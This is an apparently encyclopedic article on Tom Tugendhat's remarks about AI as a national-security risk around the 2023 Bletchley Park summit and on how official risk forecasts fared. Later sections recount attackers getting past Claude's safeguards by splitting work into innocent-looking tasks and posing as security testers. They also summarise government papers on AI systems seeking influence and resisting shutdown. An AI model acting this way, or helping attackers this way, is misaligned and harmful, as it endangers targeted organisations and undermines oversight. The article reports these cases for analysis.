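# Tom Tugendhat and AI as a national-security risk around the 2023 Bletchley Park summit

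## Tugendhat's office and the Sunak government's AI agenda

Tom Tugendhat, a British Conservative politician, was Security Minister from September 2022 to July 2024. Rishi Sunak was Prime Minister for most of that time, and his government made the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) one of its priorities. It held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Buckinghamshire. Tugendhat spoke about AI as a security threat in April 2023 and again on the eve of the summit. By then other ministers were warning of "catastrophic" risks, and their statements are easily confused with his.

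Tugendhat came to the job with a background in the military and foreign policy. His official biography, the UK government's *The Rt Hon Tom Tugendhat MBE VR MP*, records that he served in Iraq in 2003 as an Arabic-speaking intelligence officer with the Royal Marines, helped set up Afghanistan's National Security Council for the Foreign Office, and later advised the Chief of the Defence Staff. He entered Parliament in 2015 and from 2017 to 2022 chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, which scrutinises the Foreign Office. After the Conservatives lost the 2024 election, he spent most of two years on the backbenches. On 31 August 2026 he replaced Priti Patel as Shadow Foreign Secretary, according to the Institute for Government's *Shadow cabinet*. A speaker biography from May 2026, ICDS's *Tom Tugendhat*, lists advising companies in AI, digital security and financial technology among his activities.

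A Security Minister is a Home Office minister who ranks below the Home Secretary and acts on their behalf. The UK government's *Minister of State (Minister for Security)* lists five responsibilities, none of which is AI: countering terrorism, domestic state threats, cyber crime, economic crime, and serious and organised crime. A minister with this portfolio deals with AI mainly as a tool used by fraudsters, hackers or hostile states. Tugendhat also attended cabinet and had another role relevant to AI, as founder and chair of the Defending Democracy Taskforce, a cross-government group that works against foreign interference in British politics.

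### Who ran AI policy in 2023

Downing Street and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led on AI, rather than Tugendhat's office. Sunak had created DSIT in February 2023, and Michelle Donelan ran it for most of that year. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial written statement of 19 September, described the country's AI work as "led by" DSIT. The department had published the white paper on AI regulation in March, with five principles to govern the technology. By September it also had a central unit to identify and monitor AI risks across government.

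The summit was more closely tied to Sunak personally. Two Prime Minister's Representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, handled the negotiations with other countries and the AI companies. The government's announcement of the venue on 24 August, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, included quotations from Sunak, Donelan and the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, but none from a Home Office minister. A press release is weak evidence of who had influence, but the arrangements for the government's new AI research team suggest the same thing.

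That team began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, which developers can adapt to many tasks.) Ministers announced the taskforce in March 2023 in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of Britain's security and foreign policy strategy, and gave it an initial £100 million. Its early purpose was as much commercial as protective. According to the UK government's *Initial 100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build*, the money was to go into computing infrastructure and public service procurement. By the time the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair in June, the emphasis had moved towards safety research. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* compared the team to the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce and had Hogarth reporting directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology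 Secretary, not to the Home Secretary.

On 7 September the government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its mission was to build a research team inside government that could evaluate risks from the most advanced models. Hogarth admitted that when he arrived, DSIT, a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants, employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of collective experience in the field, and Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised deep access to their models.

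Because several of the risks touched national security, Hogarth put security officials on the advisory board beside AI researchers. Three of its first seven members came from that world:

- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence and cyber agency
- Matt Collins, Deputy National Security Adviser for intelligence, defence and security
- Alex van Someren, Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security

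The others were Clifford as vice-chair, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Nobody on the list represented the Home Office. GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary, so the Taskforce's intelligence expertise did not come through Tugendhat's department either.

The Home Office still had a supporting role because it was responsible for terrorism and crime, both of which featured in the government's account of what AI might do. Departments other than DSIT also held their own AI events in the weeks before the summit. Tugendhat's 31 October speech on fraud and AI was part of this surrounding activity, not the two-day summit at Bletchley.

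### What the summit was about

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event first published on 25 September, set the scope as "frontier AI", which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". An industry body that four AI companies launched in July had used similar wording. In October 2023 the term chiefly meant the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The definition is relative, so a model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* records an early complaint that the term was a moving target.

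The government chose two categories of frontier AI risk. One was misuse, the danger that a person or group uses AI to do harm. The official examples were biological attacks, cyber-attacks, the development of dangerous technologies and interference with critical systems. Officials wrote in particular of misuse by "non-state actors", a term that suggests terrorists and criminals more than rival governments. This focus left out much of what Tugendhat handled under "domestic state threats", but it was perhaps the only practical choice for a meeting to which Sunak had invited China.

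Loss of control was harder to describe. The introduction mentioned only risks that advanced AI might bring, and added that the government would want such AI to be "aligned with our values and intentions". (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.) A month later the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, was more definite and distinguished two ways in which people might lose the ability to direct or stop AI systems. People might hand over more and more decisions because the systems are cheaper or better at making them, until taking the decisions back becomes too difficult. Or the systems might themselves act to gain influence and reduce human control. Only the second requires an AI system that resists its operators, but the first makes it easier, since a system that already runs something important has less control left to gain.

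The government acknowledged that AI also carried risks such as misinformation, bias and mass automation, but argued that existing international bodies and domestic policy were better places to address them. The programme had widened a little by late October, when the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* promised discussion of frontier AI's effects on society, including election disruption, bias, crime and online safety. Ordinary fraud fits more naturally there than among bioweapons and attacks on critical systems. Tugendhat therefore chose to speak on the eve of the summit about a crime that was central to his job but marginal to the summit's agenda.

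### How "catastrophic" entered official language

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, though the official texts of 2023 set no threshold in deaths or money. An existential risk is narrower, because it threatens the survival of humanity. Officials were more guarded about existential risk. The UK Government Office for Science wrote in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, and added that many experts thought one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

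The word "catastrophic" first appeared in passing, in a description of a partner's research. The Taskforce's report of 7 September described the non-profit ARC Evals as working on "catastrophic risks from frontier AI systems".

On 19 October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported for Bloomberg, in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"*, on a draft summit communiqué dated 16 October. The draft warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the most dangerous capabilities of AI models. Sunak's government was circulating it to the countries due to attend and hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. According to the report, Sunak was behind the push, but the quoted warning was draft text rather than a public statement by him.

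A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) never used the word "catastrophic", but the risks he described went further. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, that terrorists could use it to spread destruction, and that criminals could exploit it for cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, "humanity could lose control of AI completely". He also quoted a statement by AI experts on existential risk, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". He hedged heavily, saying that such a risk was not something for people to be "losing sleep over right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen.

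According to the discussion paper, published the same day, some experts feared AI systems that seek influence, "with potentially catastrophic consequences - although this is contested". The paper carried a notice that it did not represent government policy.

Donelan was less cautious on 30 October. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, given at a series of public events around the summit, she said that the government's reports had "made clear that Frontier AI poses a range of potential risks including catastrophic risks". She then immediately mentioned loss of control and misuse by "rogue actors", but her wording leaves unclear whether she meant these as examples of catastrophic risks or as separate risks. She did say that some of the threats were uncertain. But she presented the possibility of catastrophe as a finding, although the discussion paper had attributed it to some experts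 and marked it as disputed. Her speech contains the plainest use of "catastrophic" among the ministerial statements in this sequence.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed that "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The statement is attributable to the signatories together rather than to any individual minister. The UK government highlighted the phrase in its press release on the agreement.

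A comparison of the draft that Milligan and Deutsch reported with the final Declaration shows what changed in the last two weeks.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

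The final text kept the striking adjective but dropped the most concrete account of how a catastrophe might come about. A government could sign it without accepting that AI systems might ever seek power. That probably helps explain why so many signed, and it is a reason not to read the Declaration as agreement on any particular scenario. DSIT's statement of 9 November, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), records that participants at Bletchley found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing" but expressed a range of views on which risks should come first.

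### Sunak's case for the state, and against early regulation

Sunak's Royal Society speech also made the government's main argument for treating AI as a matter of national security. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, which did not always understand what their models might become capable of and were competing to build the best ones quickly. He argued that they should not be "marking their own homework", "not least because only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". He added that only nation states had the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, had already said, in remarks carried by Nordot, that "Only nation states can provide reassurance" on the gravest national security concerns.

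Sunak left out a good reason for his claim. Whether a model's knowledge of biology is dangerous depends partly on who is trying to make a weapon and what they still lack, and intelligence agencies know more about that than a software company does. But saying that the government "can" assess a frontier model assumes it has people who understand such models, and Hogarth had found only one in DSIT that June.

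Sunak wanted to build that expertise before writing any law. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", he said. He gave two reasons: a presumption in favour of innovation, which he called a point of principle, and the difficulty of writing sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. He instead announced an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models for harms ranging from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee on 2 November, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, that the Taskforce would become this institute.

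The two halves of the speech are in tension. If companies cannot judge the risks to national security, the state needs access to their models whether or not they consent. Sunak proposed no power to compel them, and spoke instead of companies that had "trusted the UK with privileged access". His defenders could answer that access by consent was available at once, whereas a statute would have taken years and might have fixed the wrong tests in law. At Bletchley the companies did agree to support independent testing of their next models, but the government had no legal means of holding them to it.

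## What Tugendhat argued about AI and security

Tugendhat, Sunak's Security Minister, rejected the idea of stopping AI development altogether in a speech in Belfast in April 2023, six months before Sunak told the Royal Society that Britain would not rush to regulate AI. In the Belfast speech, Tugendhat looked ahead to superintelligent computers and called for a national effort to make them safe. On the eve of the summit, he spoke about fraud. In both speeches, he argued that AI lets people with little skill commit crimes that once took an expert or a gang.

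### The CYBERUK speech

Tugendhat began his speech at CYBERUK, the government's cyber security conference, with the crimes its audience deals with every day. In the speech, published on 20 April 2023 as *Security Minister CYBERUK speech*, he cited a new survey in which 32% of businesses reported a breach in the past year. An estimated 11% had suffered at least one cyber crime, at a cost of around £15,000 each. He also discussed ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals had begun to sell it as a service to groups without technical skills, which he called "a democratisation of crime".

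He expected AI to take this further by automating the search for weaknesses in a target's software, which would "cut the cost and complication of cyber attacks". This forecast has proved largely accurate. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so capable at computer security tasks. *Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026) adds that most informed observers saw the decision as partly marketing. In November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions was "enabled using AI tools", according to Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).

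Tugendhat then turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. He said models like ChatGPT were "not thinking yet" and mostly recognised and repeated patterns. But he thought AGI was looking "more possible", and that computers able to learn and develop by themselves would transform society more than almost any other advance in history.

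He was brief and rather vague about the dangers of such machines. He recalled what a pathogen can do to the world and said that Britain had to avoid "the same risk from AI". Three years after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, his audience would have understood the scale he meant. But he was only making a comparison and did not say that AI would help someone make a pathogen, whereas Sunak warned in October that AI could make it easier to build biological weapons.

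"It's not hard to see future AGI coding weapons", Tugendhat went on. He probably meant malicious code, since his next lines are about software vulnerabilities, though the phrase could cover weapons of any kind. He gave no scenario for either. He also did not describe how an AI system might come to act against its operators, although his call for AGI that people could control implies that he thought it possible.

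### His case against stopping

"Given the stakes", Tugendhat said, he could understand "the calls to stop AI development altogether". He rejected them in four steps:

1. Nobody can stop AI. The genie "won't go back in the bottle", and a government can no more prevent it than "write laws against maths".
2. Rivals will carry on regardless. He quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will rule the world", and called China, with its vast data sets, a strong rival.
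3. Democracies therefore have to stay ahead. Apart from the United States, Britain is one of only a handful that can credibly help to lead, and doing so will take investment from business as well as government.
4. Since AGI is coming anyway, the effort should go into alignment. By the time AGI exists, people should be confident that it can be "safely controlled, and aligned to our values and interests". He called this a "national mission".

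The claim that nobody can stop AI is the weakest of these. The best-known appeal of that spring, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked AI laboratories only to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter said that this was not a pause on AI development in general, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Tugendhat did not name the letter and may have had more radical proposals in mind. If the letter was his target, he was answering a demand it did not make. Even if nobody can stop AI, a handful of companies could have delayed their next models.

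The comparison with mathematics has a similar problem, because governments can restrict AI without restricting maths. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in data centres that use a great deal of power. A government can license the largest training runs or restrict chip sales, and the United States had already limited exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A government can also control who uses a finished model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted less than three weeks.

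Tugendhat also quoted Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, as saying that "technology happens because it is possible". Nuclear weapons are an awkward example for Tugendhat's case, because governments have slowed their spread by controlling uranium and plutonium, even though much of the physics has been public for decades.

Tugendhat's position has some support. Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so a limit on chips becomes less effective over time. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, no authority can recall every copy. Law can probably delay frontier development and influence who does it, perhaps for years, but it cannot make the knowledge disappear. But Tugendhat needed to show that a pause would be futile, and these points show only that it would be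 temporary, as the open letter had proposed.

His point about rivals is much better. A pause that only some developers observe gives the others an advantage, and in 2023 no one had a tested way of checking whether a foreign laboratory was complying. Britain also had no power over companies in California. Still, how much the leaders would lose by waiting six months depends on how far ahead they are, and Tugendhat did not discuss that. Rivalry can also be a reason to negotiate, as Sunak did to a limited extent when he invited China to Bletchley.

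The harder problem is that his last two steps are in tension. Staying ahead of Russia and China means moving fast, while solving alignment before AGI arrives may take time that a race does not allow. He offered no budget, no method and no plan for what to do if AGI came first. More than three years later, the alignment problem remains unsolved. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 30 November 2026) reported the government's AI Security Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. This supports Tugendhat's claim that alignment deserved a national effort, but it makes his confidence that the work could keep pace with development look optimistic.

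Parliament has continued to debate whether to stop development. In January 2026 peers debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel later introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it, and the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). So a Labour government reached the same conclusion as Tugendhat, though not necessarily for the same reasons.

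### Terrorism and radicalising chatbots

In July 2023 the Home Office published a new version of CONTEST, the government's counter-terrorism strategy. The department expected terrorists to use AI to produce propaganda and instructional material, and to plan and commit attacks. It also said that AI could greatly speed up the detection of threats.

Opposition MPs thought the government was doing too little about the risks it described. LBC's *Home Secretary 'particularly concerned' about rapid development of AI chatbots* (2023) reports that Holly Lynch, a Labour home affairs spokesperson, called concrete measures on AI "woefully lacking". Labour wanted a new offence of training chatbots to radicalise people. The Scottish National Party's Stuart McDonald asked whether the government thought legislation was needed. Home Secretary Suella Braverman, rather than Tugendhat, answered for the government.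 She said she was "particularly concerned" about how quickly companies were releasing large language models and how easily users could get round their safeguards. The only step she offered was closer dialogue with technology companies, experts and allied countries.

Tugendhat described the new CONTEST on 26 September in *Security Minister speech at International Security Expo* (2023). Most of the speech dealt with terrorism and hostile states. Near the end, he briefly welcomed the coming summit, repeated its official aim of safe and reliable frontier AI, and called AI "a generational challenge" that also brought opportunities. His one substantive point about AI was that private companies had made the most important recent advances, so agreements between governments would not be enough. He did not mention AGI or alignment.

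Labour raised chatbots again in October, when Dan Jarvis, the shadow security minister, asked whether the Home Office would ban the promotion of chatbots that encourage users to commit terrorist acts, regardless of whether they had been programmed to do so or had learned it by themselves. Tugendhat (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied on 24 October without saying yes or no. He pointed to the March white paper and the summit, and said that "rapid work" was under way to understand the risks. The Home Office was also talking to AI companies and to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, the lawyer who examines how terrorism law works in practice. Trendall, in *Terrorism*, reported the exchange for the trade site PublicTechnology.

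That reviewer, Jonathan Hall, came to think the matter was serious and legally awkward. After testing chatbots, Hall said that "Only human beings can commit terrorism offences", as Sims reported in the magazine Security Matters. If a chatbot praises a terrorist group without being told to, it is hard to say who has committed a crime. Hall added that new laws would be needed if people persisted in training terrorist chatbots. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) considered seven kinds of terrorist harm that generative AI might cause and judged chatbot radicalisation the most difficult.

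Tugendhat's reply looks evasive beside this, but in October 2023 it was perhaps also honest. The Home Office did not yet know what an offence should cover, and a badly drafted one could have caught researchers or novelists. But the gap has been slow to close. In April 2026, a Home Office minister acknowledged in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Hanson, 2026), that the Online Safety Act still did not cover some chatbots, and promised to bring them within its scope.

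### The RUSI speech on fraud

A week after answering Jarvis, Tugendhat spoke at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. He said it was the eve of the first major summit on "AI security", although the government called it a safety summit. In the speech, published as *Fraud and AI* on 31 October 2023, he described fraud as a very old crime, citing Jacob's impersonation of Esau and a Babylonian case over copper ingots. He said AI made fraud more convincing and allowed one person to commit far more of it.

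His main example was FraudGPT, a chatbot on sale on the dark web. He said it was advertised as able to write realistic phishing emails in the format a victim's bank uses and suggest where to put the malicious links. Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or money. He worried that individuals might run scams on the scale of organised gangs, and said he did not want to find that "the Artful Dodger has coded up into Al Capone".

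Tugendhat had also been fooled by a picture of Pope Francis in a fashionable puffer jacket that spread online in 2023. He took it for a photograph until he learned that it came from Midjourney, an AI image generator. He called it a harmless joke that left him "deeply uneasy", because anyone could be faked if the Pope could. He then cited a fake audio recording that appeared in Slovakia shortly before the September 2023 election. In it, a prominent politician seemed to discuss how to rig the vote, and hundreds of thousands of people heard it.

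Tugendhat argued that this was a matter of national security because fraud made up around 40% of all estimated crime in the United Kingdom and overlapped with organised crime, terrorism and hostile activity by foreign states. The 40% covers fraud of every kind, most of it committed without AI, so it measures the problem that AI might worsen rather than AI's contribution to it. Tugendhat acknowledged that "relatively few AI-powered scams have come to light so far", and said that agreements with banks, telephone companies and accountants had helped reduce reported fraud by 13% over the previous year.

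The remedies he listed were for the most part general ones: the Online Safety Act, a new fraud charter with the technology industry, and an international fraud summit in London the following March. He also wanted to use AI against fraud, and said that software was already stopping millions of scam texts. He ended with three questions:

- How can developers build safe AI models that are "resilient to criminal intent"?
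- How can AI help to identify and remove harmful content quickly, given that most fraud starts online?
- What should governments do globally to balance progress and growth with safety and security?

Tugendhat said that these questions matched the aims of the summit. The one about criminal intent did, since misuse was one of the two risks the government had chosen for Bletchley, but the one about harmful content had more to do with regulating social media. None of the questions concerned loss of control. Tugendhat did use the word "misaligned" in the speech, but he was referring to poor coordination between the police, industry and governments.

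### FraudGPT and the Slovak recording in later research

Tugendhat was right to say that FraudGPT "claims" to do things, because researchers have had trouble finding out what it was. *Malla* (2024), an academic study of malicious services built on language models, collected 25 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums. It records FraudGPT as first appearing in July 2023 at €90 a month, with malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites among its functions. The study names or describes the underlying model for some competitors but leaves that entry blank for FraudGPT. *Hype vs. Realität*, a German-language report by the security company Trend Micro whose examples include FraudGPT, found that many supposed criminal AI tools were fakes or "wrappers", thin programs that pass a customer's request to somebody else's model.

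So FraudGPT was poor evidence that criminals had a powerful new tool in 2023, but better evidence of demand, which has lasted. Rapid7, another security company, wrote in 2026 that some criminal AI services are useful to their buyers while others are public models resold at inflated prices. It thought the technology mattered mainly because it saves time and lowers the skill a criminal needs, as Tugendhat had predicted. Trend Micro reported in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that by the end of 2025 criminal AI was increasingly causing harm "at an industrial scale". Both companies sell protection against such crime and have a commercial reason to stress it, but both also pointed out the fakes.

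The politician in the Slovak recording was Michal Šimečka, whose liberal party, Progressive Slovakia, finished second. After that result, the clip was widely cited as a deepfake that had swung an election. Tugendhat was more careful and said "Who knows how many votes it changed". Many people who heard the clip may have disbelieved it or already decided how to vote, so its effect can't be judged from the size of its audience. Research on later elections gives some reason to doubt that it changed the result. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told a parliamentary committee that it had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected results in 2024. Such material was scarce compared with ordinary false statements, and it mostly reached people who already agreed with it. Slovakia could still have been an exception, since the clip appeared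 in the last days of a close campaign and left Šimečka little time to rebut it.

### The word "catastrophic" and the move from AGI to crime

Tugendhat did not use the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction" in any of the three speeches, and "catastrophic" is also absent from his replies to Parliament of 24 October 2023 and 17 January 2024. A writer could fairly call the pathogen comparison in the CYBERUK speech a warning of catastrophic risk, as long as it is clear that the term is the writer's own. The RUSI speech does not support that description, because the harms in it are stolen savings, a deceived electorate and more crime, which are serious but familiar to Home Office ministers.

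Tugendhat's emphasis clearly changed between April and October. He did not explain why, so his reasons can only be inferred. The most likely explanation is a division of labour. In April the government had barely begun to organise its work on frontier AI, and a minister interested in the subject could speak about it broadly. By October Downing Street and DSIT had taken charge of the extreme risks, which left the Home Office with crime. Consistent with this, Tugendhat (2024) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 17 January, that the Home Office had supported the summit by "running side events on fraud and preventing child sexual exploitation". The RUSI gathering was probably the fraud event, given its date and subject.

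Better examples may also have contributed. FraudGPT went on sale in July and the Slovak recording came out in September, so he could not have cited either in April. He may also have come to think AGI was less urgent, though nothing he said suggests it. At RUSI he repeated that "we cannot put the genie back in the bottle", and he still argued that the state should manage the technology rather than try to halt it.

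### His statements since January 2024

In his last months as Security Minister, Tugendhat dealt with AI mainly as a threat to elections. Donelan told MPs that Tugendhat and the Defending Democracy Taskforce led the government's work on election deepfakes, while her department had "a seat at the table", according to LBC's *'Robust mechanisms' will fight AI deepfakes before election, minister says*. In *Elections*, a written answer of 30 January, Tugendhat (2024) described DSIT as the lead department on AI and a member of the taskforce. Rowe reported in *Election warning about deepfakes* that Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had hoped to question both ministers, but on 22 May Sunak called the general election before it could.

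Since then he seems to have said very little about AI in public. TheyWorkForYou, a website that tracks the work of MPs, listed eight recent written questions from him in June 2026, about a train service to Gatwick, water supplies, protected landscapes and asylum housing. The speeches listed with them did not discuss AI either. He may have spoken about it elsewhere, since the list is short and covers only recent activity, and he has advised companies in the field. But there is no clear sign that he has withdrawn his case against a pause, or defended it again now that AI is far more capable than it was in 2023.

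## What the government's risk papers said and how their forecasts fared

Six days before Tugendhat spoke at RUSI, the government published three papers on the risks of AI to inform the discussions at Bletchley. He wrote none of them, but they show what officials and their advisers believed at the time, which helps to separate the claims he had in common with them from the ones he made alone. By late 2026, several of the papers' forecasts could also be checked.

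### Who wrote the papers

The eight outside experts who reviewed the main discussion paper included Yoshua Bengio, who feared that people might lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The UK government noted that the reviewers had only offered comments and that the paper did not represent their views.

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote Annex A after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. It thanked officials from the Home Office, GCHQ and the National Crime Agency in the acknowledgements. Tugendhat's department therefore had some part in the work, though nothing connects him to it personally. Like the discussion paper, Annex A carries a notice that it is not government policy.

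The third paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, names no authors and has no such notice. Generative AI means systems that create new text, images or other content. Officials drew on intelligence assessments, research and expert opinion, and left out military uses. In its press release, the government credited intelligence assessments as a source for the whole report, but its list of the three parts mentions them only for Annex B. Annex B does not discuss loss of control or existential risk. The official warnings on those subjects came from published research and expert consultation, so it would be misleading to call them intelligence findings.

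The UK government updated the papers' web page in April 2025. According to its change log, the update only added Annex C, a longer report on scenarios for 2030, so the forecasts are still those of October 2023.

### How Annex B expressed probability

Annex B uses British intelligence analysts' "probability yardstick", a scale that gives everyday words a fixed numerical meaning. On this scale, "unlikely" means a 25 to 35% chance, not "hardly ever".

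| Judgement in Annex B | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will help less skilled attackers attempt attacks once beyond them | "almost certainly" | 95–100% |
| Dependence on physical supply chains will still hold back sophisticated AI-assisted terrorist attacks | "almost certainly" | 95–100% |
| Criminals' use of AI will make scams, fraud and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated | "highly likely" | 80–90% |
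| AI will speed up some related technologies, such as quantum computing or biotechnology | "realistic possibility" | 40–50% |
| AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 | "unlikely" | 25–35% |
| Open-source models will overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 | "highly unlikely" | 10–20% |

Some of the most important judgements were comparisons, with no figure for the size of the risk. Officials thought that by 2025 generative AI was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones", and that digital risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images were the most likely to materialise and would do the most damage.

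The deadline is also unclear, because most of the forecasts run "to 2025" but one passage refers to the next 18 months, which ended in about April 2025. Events with a probability of 25 to 35% should happen about three times in ten, so even a fully automated attack in 2025 would not have shown that the officials had judged badly.

### Cyberattacks and fraud

Tugendhat agreed most closely with the papers about crime. Like the officials, he expected AI to help people commit serious offences that they lacked the skill for. His RUSI speech covered fraud, fakes and phishing, all of which Annex B lists as digital risks. He may well have read it by then, although he did not cite it. If anything, he was more cautious than the officials, as he told his audience that few AI-powered scams had come to light.

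In April, however, he had predicted that AI would automate the search for weaknesses in software. Six months later the officials judged experiments in "vulnerability discovery" to be "significantly less mature" than AI's use in phishing or in copying malicious software. The two views are compatible because Tugendhat gave no date and did not claim that AI would run whole attacks. Later models turned out to be very good at finding software weaknesses.

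The best test of the forecast on automated hacking came in September 2025, when Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. To get past Claude's safeguards, they split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping a security firm test its defences. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit their weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

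Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets, built the framework that directed Claude, and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to full autonomy. The forecast held because the attacks were not fully automated, but they came close less than two years after officials had written that such hacking tools were immature.

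Progress was faster still in 2026. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model had solved before April 2025. A newer version that AISI tested a month later captured the network in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

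These networks were easier than real ones because they had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had given it initial access. The tests therefore show that AI can take over a small, poorly protected network on its own, but not how it would do against a well-defended one. There is less doubt that models' hacking abilities are growing quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

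Annex B's most confident forecast, that AI would help less skilled attackers, has also come true. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a review of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reported that the methods of the Chinese operation had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. A political activist with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking individuals and a state spy had each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic thought such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one criminal case, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic had already concluded, from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, that technical skill no longer separated the dangerous attackers from the rest. The company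 sees only what people do with its own models, and it chose the cases in its review because they were unusual, so those cases are weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

The officials had also thought criminals less likely to succeed in using AI to create new kinds of malicious software by 2025. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its software and, if they did, rewrite it until they no longer could. This doesn't contradict the forecast, because the group was spying rather than stealing for profit and was altering tools it already had. But defenders have long relied on making attackers start again each time a tool is recognised, and starting again is much less work for an attacker when AI does the rewriting.

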